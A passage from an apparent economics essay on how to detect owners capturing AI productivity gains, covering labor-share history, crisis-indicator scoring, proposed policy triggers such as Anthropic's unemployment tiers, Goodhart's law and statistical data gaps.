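Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found no trend in the official labor share from 1948 to 1987, when it averaged 64.6%. A flat share means that pay, measured in output prices, grew as fast as productivity. A good indicator of capture should therefore have given no warning from 1947 to 1973.

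Profits would have given a signal. *Profits Byte* (2004), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, gives profits and interest as a share of corporate income. The after-tax figure for 1950 can be calculated from the other two.

| Year | Before tax | Tax on that income | After tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 23.3% | 51.7% | 11.3% |
| 1965 | 21.8% | 37.0% | 13.7% |
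| 2003 | 18.7% | just under 21% | 14.8% |

A warning threshold of 20% for the before-tax share would have been crossed in 1950 and 1965, when workers were getting their usual part of the gains, but not in 2003, when the labor share was falling. The after-tax share ranks the episodes better because the government took more than half of capital's income in 1950, and the public also counts as a recipient of the gains. But the after-tax share also reached a record in 1965, so treating every new record as a warning would still have produced a false alarm.

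The labor share itself would have given some false alarms. It usually falls by about 1.3 points after a recession, and five recessions ended between 1949 and 1970, so an alarm set to trigger at a one-point fall could have been wrong five times in that period.

An indicator based on shifts between industries would have given a longer false alarm. Between 1948 and 1987, output moved from manufacturing to services, which at first paid out a smaller share of their income as wages. By itself, that shift would have lowered the payroll share by 2.7 points, according to Elsby and colleagues. But the payroll share also rose within industries, especially in education and health services, where it went from 50% to 84%, and the two effects roughly canceled. An indicator that tracks the growth of AI suppliers would also need to track payroll shares within other industries.

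Regional incomes would have given no alarm, correctly, because poorer states were still catching up with richer ones.

### The boom of the late 1990s

During the dot-com boom, the labor share rose. Elsby and colleagues attribute roughly half of its rise and fall between 1998 and 2003 to technology and investment banking, which produced only about 7% of the sector's output. In computer and electronics manufacturing, pay rose from 75% of value added in 1996 to 112% in 2000, and in information and data processing it reached 181%. Pay can exceed the value a company adds because recorded pay includes gains on stock options, which the company provides in shares rather than cash.

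The first profit figures were wrong for the same reason. Companies' accounts generally did not treat options as an expense, and the BEA relied on those accounts until tax records arrived one and two years later. Himmelberg, Mahoney and colleagues (2004), in *Recent Revisions to Corporate Profits*, estimate that employees exercised $68.6 billion of options in 1997 and $197.4 billion in 2000. The BEA's figure for the growth of after-tax profits in 2000 changed as follows:

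| Published | Growth in profits in 2000 |
|---|---|
| July 2001 | +9.7% |
| July 2002 | +1.7% |
| December 2003 | −1.7% |

In July 2001, profits appeared to have reached a record $574 billion in 2000. Later data put the peak in 1997, at $552 billion. For a while, gains on stock options raised recorded pay without lowering recorded profits, so a reader of the statistics would have concluded that workers and owners were both doing unusually well.

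The BEA's revisions to 2026 profits have been small so far, which is only modestly reassuring because the tax records for that year have not arrived yet. In the last boom, revisions cut the level of profits by 9 to 11%. If employees of AI companies are now exercising options on a similar scale, current figures could overstate both profits and the pay of ordinary workers.

### The fall after 2000

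The labor share declined from its 2001 high to a postwar low after the 2008 recession, and averaged 58.3% from 2010 to 2012. Think tanks noticed the decline early. In March 2004, CEPR noted that employees' total compensation had risen only 2.9% in more than two years of recovery, while capital's after-tax share was at a record high. In May, the Center for Effective Government's *Corporate Profits at Record Highs, While Labor Compensation at 38-year Lows* (2004) reported that labor's share of GDP had dropped from 67% to 63% since 2001. Those levels are too high for GDP and probably refer to income net of depreciation, but the report was right that labor's share had fallen.

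Economists took much longer to establish the decline. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013) found that labor's share of global corporate output had fallen five percentage points in 35 years, with downward trends in 42 of 59 countries. Elsby and colleagues published their study a few months later.

| Date | Event | Years since the 2001 high |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | CEPR and Center for Effective Government publish warnings | 3 |
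| 2005 | Official labor share drops below 60% for the first time | 4 |
| June 2013 | Karabarbounis and Neiman's working paper | 12 |
| Fall 2013 | Elsby and colleagues' study | 12 |
| 2014 | Karabarbounis and Neiman's paper in a journal | 13 |

The delay in recognizing the decline in labor's share is longer if the decline is dated earlier. Elsby and colleagues see a downward trend from the late 1980s, and Karabarbounis and Neiman see one from the early 1980s, about thirty years before their paper. Some economists had found declines sooner, for example in Western Europe during the 1980s. But a broad 2002 study cited by Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share rose in rich countries between 1960 and 1997.

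The official series was available every quarter, so missing data can't explain a gap of eight or nine years. An alarm set to trigger at record lows would have gone off by 2005. But the drop was hard to interpret because the labor share normally falls in a recovery, the dot-com boom had raised the starting point, and the treatment of the self-employed accounted for about a third of the apparent decline. Anyone who called the fall permanent in 2004 was right, but the evidence then was thin. The New York Fed economists who compared the post-COVID cycle with earlier ones had the same difficulty.

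The official labor share also did not show a larger change in how pay was divided among workers. The lower-paid 90% of employees earned 75% of payroll compensation in 1948 and 54% in 2010. Total payroll compensation fell from about 57% of output to about 53%, so these employees' share of output fell from roughly 43% to 29%. Most of the fall in the official share came after 2000, but top earners had been taking a growing part of pay since the 1980s. An indicator that excluded top earners would probably have given a warning well before the official one.

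Even in 2013 economists disagreed about why labor's share of income had fallen. Elsby and colleagues calculated that industries' exposure to imports could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share. Neiman, who with Karabarbounis had proposed cheaper investment goods as the explanation, wrote in a published comment that this part of the study was not convincing.

By then the share had also begun a partial recovery from its 2011 low. Like Engels's book, the diagnosis came near a turning point, although this recovery did not last.

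### Scoring an indicator

Researchers on financial crises have a standard way to score this kind of record. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching several economic indicators, such as exports. When one of them crosses a threshold, it counts as a warning of a currency crisis within the next 24 months. The score is the false-alarm rate divided by the rate of correct warnings:

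score = [F / (F + Q)] / [C / (C + M)]

F is the number of false alarms, Q the number of quiet periods without a warning, C the number of correct warnings and M the number of missed crises. An indicator that gives warnings at random scores about 1, and lower scores are better.

Suppose an indicator of capture covers forty five-year periods. Capture occurs in four of them, and the indicator gives a warning in three of those four. It also gives six false alarms and stays silent in the other 30 periods. The false-alarm rate is 6/36, or 16.7%, and the rate of correct warnings is 3/4, or 75%. Six of the nine warnings were wrong, even though the score of 0.22 (16.7% divided by 75%) looks good.

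Both results are correct because capture is rare. Before a warning, the odds against capture are 36 to 4, or 9 to 1. A warning divides those odds by 4.5 (1/0.22), which brings them to about 2 to 1. The same indicator's warnings would be right 82% of the time if capture occurred in half of all periods, but only about 10% of the time if it occurred in one period out of forty. In the example, the score would have to be below 0.11 for a warning to be more likely right than wrong.

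An indicator that rarely gives a warning can also have a low score. The table compares three thresholds for the same forty periods, with the example in the middle row.

| Threshold | Correct | Missed | False alarms | Quiet | Score | Warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 0.22 | 67% |
| Loose | 4 | 0 | 10 | 26 | 0.28 | 71% |

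The strict threshold has the best score but misses three out of four episodes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed episode does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 31 units for the strict threshold, 16 for the medium one and 10 for the loose one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the totals are 4, 7 and 10, and the strict threshold is best. Kaminsky and colleagues chose thresholds to balance the two risks, but the score alone doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

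Edison's Federal Reserve study, *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, found that the method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, notes that it has a high rate of false alarms and cannot predict exactly when a crisis will come.

### Too few episodes to set a threshold

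Currency and banking crises are common enough to test an indicator's warning threshold. Kaminsky (2000) examined 102 of them in 20 countries. The much smaller record of captured productivity gains includes one American episode since 1947 and a disputed British one, and official data on the US labor share cover only about sixteen five-year periods.

With so few cases, reclassifying one can change the results a great deal. If one of the three correct warnings in the example was for Britain, and Crafts is right that labor's share did not fall there, that warning becomes a false alarm. The score then worsens from 0.22 to 0.28, and seven of the nine warnings are wrong.

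Chance matters even more, because an indicator that catches three episodes out of four could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% at 95% confidence. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, the score could be anywhere from 0.17 (very good) to 0.86 (little better than guessing). That range is too wide to choose between a trigger at a two-point fall in the labor share and one at a three-point fall.

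Other countries could supply more cases. Karabarbounis and Neiman's data cover 59 countries, and the labor share fell in 42 of them. But most of these declines happened in the same decades, and cheaper computers or more open trade may have caused many of them at once. If so, the 42 countries provide much less information than 42 separate episodes would.

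## Turning indicators into triggers for policy

A trigger is a rule that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a set level. There are too few past episodes to calculate that level, so anyone writing a trigger has to judge how far to trust each indicator. The table grades the six indicators on the four tests. For lag, "good" means the figure appears within about two months.

| Indicator | Lag | Reliability | Attribution to AI | Resistance to manipulation |
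|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Good: five weeks | Fair: revisions of up to 0.6 points | Poor: recessions, tariffs and older trends also move it | Fair: hard to move nationally, easy at one firm |
| Pay and hiring in AI-exposed jobs | Good: two months for payroll data | Fair: adjusting for education at least halves the hiring gap | Fair: researchers can compare exposed and unexposed jobs | Fair: employers choose job titles and can use contractors |
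| Markups and profits | Good for profits, poor for markups | Fair for profits, poor for markups | Poor: tariffs, oil prices and chip sales also raise profits | Poor: companies choose server lifetimes and the country where profit appears |
| Price pass-through | Fair: monthly indexes, but years for studies of who gained | Poor: estimates of software inflation ran from 1% to 73% | Poor: industries differ for many other reasons | Poor: discounts and usage limits are private |
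| Compute ownership | Good: companies buy chips before the chips earn money | Fair: wide ranges for recent quarters | Good: AI is what the chips are for | Poor: leases and special-purpose companies |
| Regional wages | Fair: five months | Poor: one-time stock payouts | Poor: bank bonuses look the same | Fair: employers choose where to report remote staff |

No indicator gets a good grade for reliability. Compute ownership has the best grades on the other criteria, but it shows only who could capture a gain, not who has. The labor share is published quickly, but if capture lowered it by half a point a year, the decline would still take more than a year to stand out from revisions to the data.

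### Indicators that check each other

When the ten-worker firm keeps its price at $10 after adopting AI, its labor share falls from 60% to 54.5%. If it cuts the price to $9.50 instead, the labor share still falls, to 57.4% of $1,045 in revenue, but buyers save $55 and the owners gain $45. A falling labor share is therefore stronger evidence of capture when the industry's prices aren't falling too.

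Several other pairs are useful.

| Warning | What to check | Result that weakens the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The labor share falls | The share without depreciation and production taxes | It holds steady |
| Young workers lose jobs in exposed occupations | Total pay at the same firms as a share of value added | It holds steady |
| Corporate profits rise | Profits of AI suppliers and of their customers, separately | Only suppliers' profits rise, as in any investment boom |
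| A few companies own more of the chips | The price of renting compute | It keeps falling |
| Average pay jumps in one county | The Employment Cost Index for the area | It grows at the national rate |

Requiring warnings from two indicators prevents many false alarms. The example indicator caught 75% of episodes and gave false alarms in 16.7% of quiet periods, and two of every three of its warnings were wrong. If two such indicators have unrelated errors, both give a false alarm in only 2.8% of quiet periods, and 69% of joint warnings are right. However, both warn in only 56% of episodes.

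The improvement disappears if the errors are related. The labor share and profits per unit of output both depend on the same national accounts, and tariff changes can move both. Private payroll records are better to pair with the labor share because they come from a different source.

### What AI companies and economists have proposed

The most detailed proposal comes from Anthropic (2026), whose June framework ties policy to the unemployment rate.

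| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with workers changing jobs quickly | Investment accounts for every American, insurance against lower pay in a new job, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, payments to people who have used it up, rules that slow job cuts |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and a universal basic income among the options |

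Anthropic also wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share, because people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. It doesn't say what level of any of these should trigger a policy, and it gives no number for the third tier. The highest monthly unemployment rate since 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25%.

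The order of the tiers also affects Anthropic's own finances. Anthropic would have to pay levies on AI use, measured by tokens, compute or revenue, but these appear only as options in the third tier. Its first tier, however, would let the investment accounts hold shares in AI companies before any job losses appear. Anthropic also accepts that AI companies would be obliged to share very large returns broadly, though it doesn't yet endorse any particular tax.

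OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", but doesn't specify which statistic to use or what level would trigger the expansion. The list also includes a public wealth fund and a shift of taxes toward capital, neither tied to a trigger. OpenAI released its ideas on April 6, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory, and reports more than 400 responses by June.

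A rule about disruption *from AI* requires somebody to decide what AI caused, which most indicators cannot show. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem by using the overall unemployment rate.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, come closest to proposing a policy trigger for capture. They suggest that the government could begin buying company shares for the public if capital's share of income rose above a preset level. Separately, it could start helping displaced workers if unemployment stayed above a threshold.

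Some people doubt that governments will adopt such rules. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July workshop of 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organizations. Some groups proposed automatic trigger points, and others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis.

### The case for and against unemployment

The unemployment rate comes out every month, usually within about a week of the month's end, and later revisions are small. People understand it, and no single company can move it. A false alarm does little harm when the policy is unemployment insurance, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need the money too.

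But unemployment doesn't rise if the firm's ten workers keep their jobs while the owners keep the whole gain. Something like this happened after 2000. The labor share dropped below 60% for the first time in 2005, when unemployment averaged 5.1%. Unemployment never exceeded 6.3% between 2001 and 2007, so Anthropic's second tier would have missed the main American episode of capture. Since 1948, the rate has reached 10% only in 1982 and 1983, in one month of 2009, and in the spring and summer of 2020, all during or just after deep recessions.

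It could even miss severe job loss. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and labor force participation falls by 4. If 62 of every 100 adults are in the labor force and 4.5% of those are unemployed, about 59 have jobs. After the change, 58 are in the labor force, 6.5% of them are unemployed, and 54 have jobs. Five fewer adults in every 100 have jobs, but the unemployment rate is still well below 10%. The share of adults with jobs, which comes from the same monthly survey, would be a better trigger, although it also falls as the population ages.

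### Extended Benefits

The United States has had an automatic trigger for extending unemployment benefits since 1970, when Congress created the Extended Benefits program. In states with high unemployment, people can collect unemployment insurance for 13 or 20 weeks beyond the usual 26. One of the program's thresholds is an unemployment rate of 6.5%. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national rate didn't reach it until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession.

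They also tested a faster rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, that starts benefits when unemployment rises half a point above its lowest level of the past year. When the national rate set off the rule, state unemployment rose by at least another point within six months in about half the cases and never fell. With separate rules for each state, unemployment often stayed flat or fell afterward. This was partly because the first state figures were wrong. A faster rule also pays out when jobs are still fairly easy to find.

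Congress has extended unemployment benefits by separate laws in each recession of the past four decades. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the automatic rules, at the same total cost, would have reached people when jobs were less scarce. But the extensions Congress passed were erratic. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. The think tank AEI objects that proposed automatic rules would have paid out far more than Congress did in the Great Recession and the pandemic. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, whose simulation covers 2001 to 2015, estimate that some designs would have added almost no cost. The extra cost depends on the thresholds and on whether the pandemic is included.

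The program has also switched off too early. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues) traces the problem to the insured unemployment rate, which counts people on regular benefits but not those who have moved to an extension. In Minnesota it fell to 4.80% in late 2020, below the 5% threshold, and 25,302 people stopped receiving Extended Benefits. With people on extensions included, the rate would have been 7.41% and rising. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories and affected more than 300,000 people. Congress had to step in twice over the same problem during the Great Recession, according to Brookings' *Unemployment insurance extended benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes*.

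Longer benefits can also affect the unemployment rate. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) finds that extensions have substantial effects on unemployment when benefits are still short and minimal effects when they are already long. Anthropic's evidence that extensions barely discourage people from looking for work comes from the Great Recession and the pandemic, when benefits were already long. An early trigger would extend benefits while they are still short, so it might raise unemployment enough to keep the extension in place.

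A trigger based on the labor share would have similar problems. If Congress had set the threshold at 53%, the policy would have started in August 2026, when the first figure for the second quarter was 52.9%. By November the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised that figure up to about 53.4%. In December it revised the third-quarter figure down from 53.0% to 52.7%, and the policy would have started again. Waiting for two consecutive quarters below the threshold would have avoided the false start but delayed the policy by several months.

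Deciding when to end a policy would be harder still. The 5% rule for Extended Benefits applies only if the insured rate is at least 120% of its average in the same season of the previous two years, so a state where unemployment stays high without rising stops qualifying. A labor share rule that compared each year with the previous two would end the policy just as capture became permanent. A wage subsidy could also switch off its own trigger, because it would raise recorded pay even if employers shared none of the gains.

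### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it for control. He was writing about the money supply, but his observation, now called Goodhart's law, also applies to at least three of the indicators.

Suppose a levy on AI exempts firms whose labor share, the part of value added paid to labor, is at least 55%. The ten-worker firm that kept its whole gain is at 54.5%. If its owner also works there and moves $10 from profit to salary, the share rises to 55.5% and the firm escapes the levy. Smith and colleagues showed that owners relabeled income when the tax saving was only $4 to $7 per $100, so even a small levy could produce the same response.

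**Compute ownership.** In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips with both high computing power and fast links between chips. Nvidia soon began selling legal versions with slower links. A cap on H100-equivalents, which count only 8-bit operations, would probably lead to more chips that do the same work with 4-bit operations. Companies could also lease chips instead of buying them.

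**Hiring in exposed jobs.** Researchers infer exposure from job titles, which employers choose. If a rule penalized firms for hiring fewer junior programmers, a firm could call its remaining juniors "project associates" and drop out of the exposed group. Payroll data would then show a decline in junior programmers that hadn't happened, and real declines might go uncounted.

In all three cases, the companies that would pay can influence the measure. A national statistic that triggers a benefit for workers is much safer, since no firm would hire or fire people to change the country's unemployment rate. But the government could still gain from changing a national figure.

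### Better data on AI use and spending

Measures of AI use vary too much to serve as a policy trigger. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 essay by Goldschlag for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, lists estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that range from 9% to 78%. The fastest official source is a Census Bureau survey sent every two weeks to panels of about 200,000 firms, of which 10 to 15% answer. The bureau withholds about 28% of the survey's state-level figures because they might reveal confidential information.

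Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, most of which build on existing records. The Census Bureau could add occupations to its quarterly job data, which come from nearly every employer's unemployment insurance reports. It could then link those records to survey answers about AI to compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring elsewhere. Employers already report each new hire to a government directory within 20 days, so using those reports would make the figures available sooner. He also suggests asking firms how many hires and layoffs were due to AI, though he expects them to find that harder to answer over time. If the answers affected a levy, Goodhart's law would apply to them too.

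These changes would improve the data on jobs and pay. None of the eleven is designed to measure profits or prices, so they wouldn't show who received the rest of a gain. The Census Bureau planned to ask firms in its 2025 annual survey how much they spend on AI. That question would help more because it directly measures the part of a gain that goes to AI suppliers. But by mid-2026 the Bureau had published only the survey's 2023 results, so the first AI spending figures are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

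The American Economic Association had discussed similar gaps with 40 economists and other experts in January 2025. Its summary of the session, *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that yes-or-no questions about AI use will soon be useless because every business will use AI in some form. It suggests asking whether firms build AI themselves, buy it as a service or get it inside other products. Participants also wanted data on competition in each market, because competition affects whether savings reach buyers as lower prices or stay with firms as profit. They added that if firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their records, studies of the firms that do will understate the losses.

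The national accounts also miss most of the gain from free services. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, give the example of ChatGPT, which had about 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users in May 2025, so about 96% of users paid nothing. They also expect AI to make personalized pricing more common. If an airline charges each passenger a different fare, there may be no "average" price for an index to follow, which makes pass-through very hard to measure.

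### Should AI companies report usage?

Anthropic supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish studies of how people use their products, but each company covers only its own customers and can stop publishing at any time. Usage data also don't show who keeps the productivity gains.

Sales data would be more useful. Suppose AI companies reported what each business customer paid after discounts, and the Census Bureau matched the customers to its own records, as Goldschlag proposes. If law firms' AI bills rose from 1% to 5% of their revenue while the hours they saved stayed the same, suppliers would be taking more of the gain. The companies would object that customer lists are commercially sensitive, but federal law already bars statistical agencies from using confidential survey data for enforcement, and that protection could cover sales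 data too. The government then couldn't use the reports to tax a particular company, so companies would have less reason to falsify them. I think mandatory reporting is justified on those terms.

### The independence of the statistical agencies

On August 1, 2025, hours after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. A trigger tied to official statistics would give presidents another motive to interfere with them. If a $50 billion program starts when the labor share falls below 53%, a change of a tenth of a point can decide whether the money is spent.

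A sliding scale reduces that temptation. If the program grows steadily from nothing at 54% to $50 billion at 52%, each tenth of a point changes spending by $2.5 billion. The scale also limits the damage from honest revisions. An error of 0.6 points would misdirect $15 billion instead of starting or stopping the whole program.

Money and cooperation are as important as independence. The 2025 shutdown kept the Bureau from conducting its October household survey, so there is no US unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. The Bureau also stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities that year because it lacked the resources. The administration's 2026 budget request would cut the Bureau's funding by about 8%. Participants in the AEA session had already warned that budget cuts could threaten the business surveys on AI.

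The response rate for the household survey fell from about 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025. The smaller sample increases random error by only about 15%, since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A larger danger is that the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. If people who have lost jobs are harder to reach, the main trigger in Anthropic's framework could read too low when job losses are high.

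Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag the signals that should trigger a policy, and compares it to the Council of Economic Advisers. That council works for the president, so it is a poor model for deciding when a trigger has been met. It would be safer to write the trigger formula into law, specify which published version of the data counts, and require a check against a private source.

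### Matching the policy to who gains

Dynan and colleagues describe four ways that AI could change the US economy over thirty years. The table shows changes relative to the Congressional Budget Office's projections, and each scenario adds its responses to those of the scenarios above it.

| Who receives the extra income | GDP | Unemployment | Labor share | Responses to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
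| Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | Same | Same | Keep benefits and public services in line with GDP |
| The richest fifth | +16% | Same | Same | More progressive taxes, wider benefits, free or cheap public services |
| The richest fifth, while others lose jobs and struggle to find new ones | +16% | +1 point | Same | Longer unemployment insurance, wage insurance, training |
| Owners of capital in the richest fifth | +35% | +2 points | Falls steeply | Public jobs, earlier retirement, basic income, higher capital taxes, public ownership of shares |

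The second scenario wouldn't set off a trigger based on unemployment or the labor share. The richest fifth receive the whole gain, but as both pay and profit, in the usual proportions. Detecting it takes a measure that separates top earners from everyone else, such as the share of national output paid to the lower-paid 90% of employees, which fell far more than the official labor share suggested.

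In the fourth scenario, a labor share of 60% would fall by half a point a year to about 44%, which is fast enough for a trigger based on the labor share to detect.

The government also receives less of the gain in the fourth scenario. AI adds twice as much to economic growth as in the second, but federal debt is lower by the same 49% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income would be taxed at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for the average income of the richest fifth. At the higher rate, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. Higher taxes on capital would recover some of the lost revenue, but they would also discourage investment, and companies could move some of their investment abroad.

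Public ownership of shares avoids part of that problem, because a company that hides income from the tax authorities still wants to pay its shareholders. It raises other questions, such as which companies to buy, whether politicians would influence them and whether the government should borrow to invest. It also works badly with a trigger, because investors bid up share prices when they expect profits, long before capital's share of income has risen. If prices have doubled by the time the rise appears in the data, $100 billion buys half as many shares as before.

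Dynan and colleagues accept that waiting lets policymakers target the problems that actually appear. But by then, owners who have gained a great deal may have the influence to block a response, and much of the debate over Chinese imports began only after the damage had set in. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small versions of some policies now, such as a limited program for displaced workers and modest purchases of shares, and expanding them if the harsher scenarios arrive. The share purchases would be cheap insurance if kept small, and they avoid the cost of buying late. Unemployment benefits are better suited to a trigger because the government can start and stop them within weeks.
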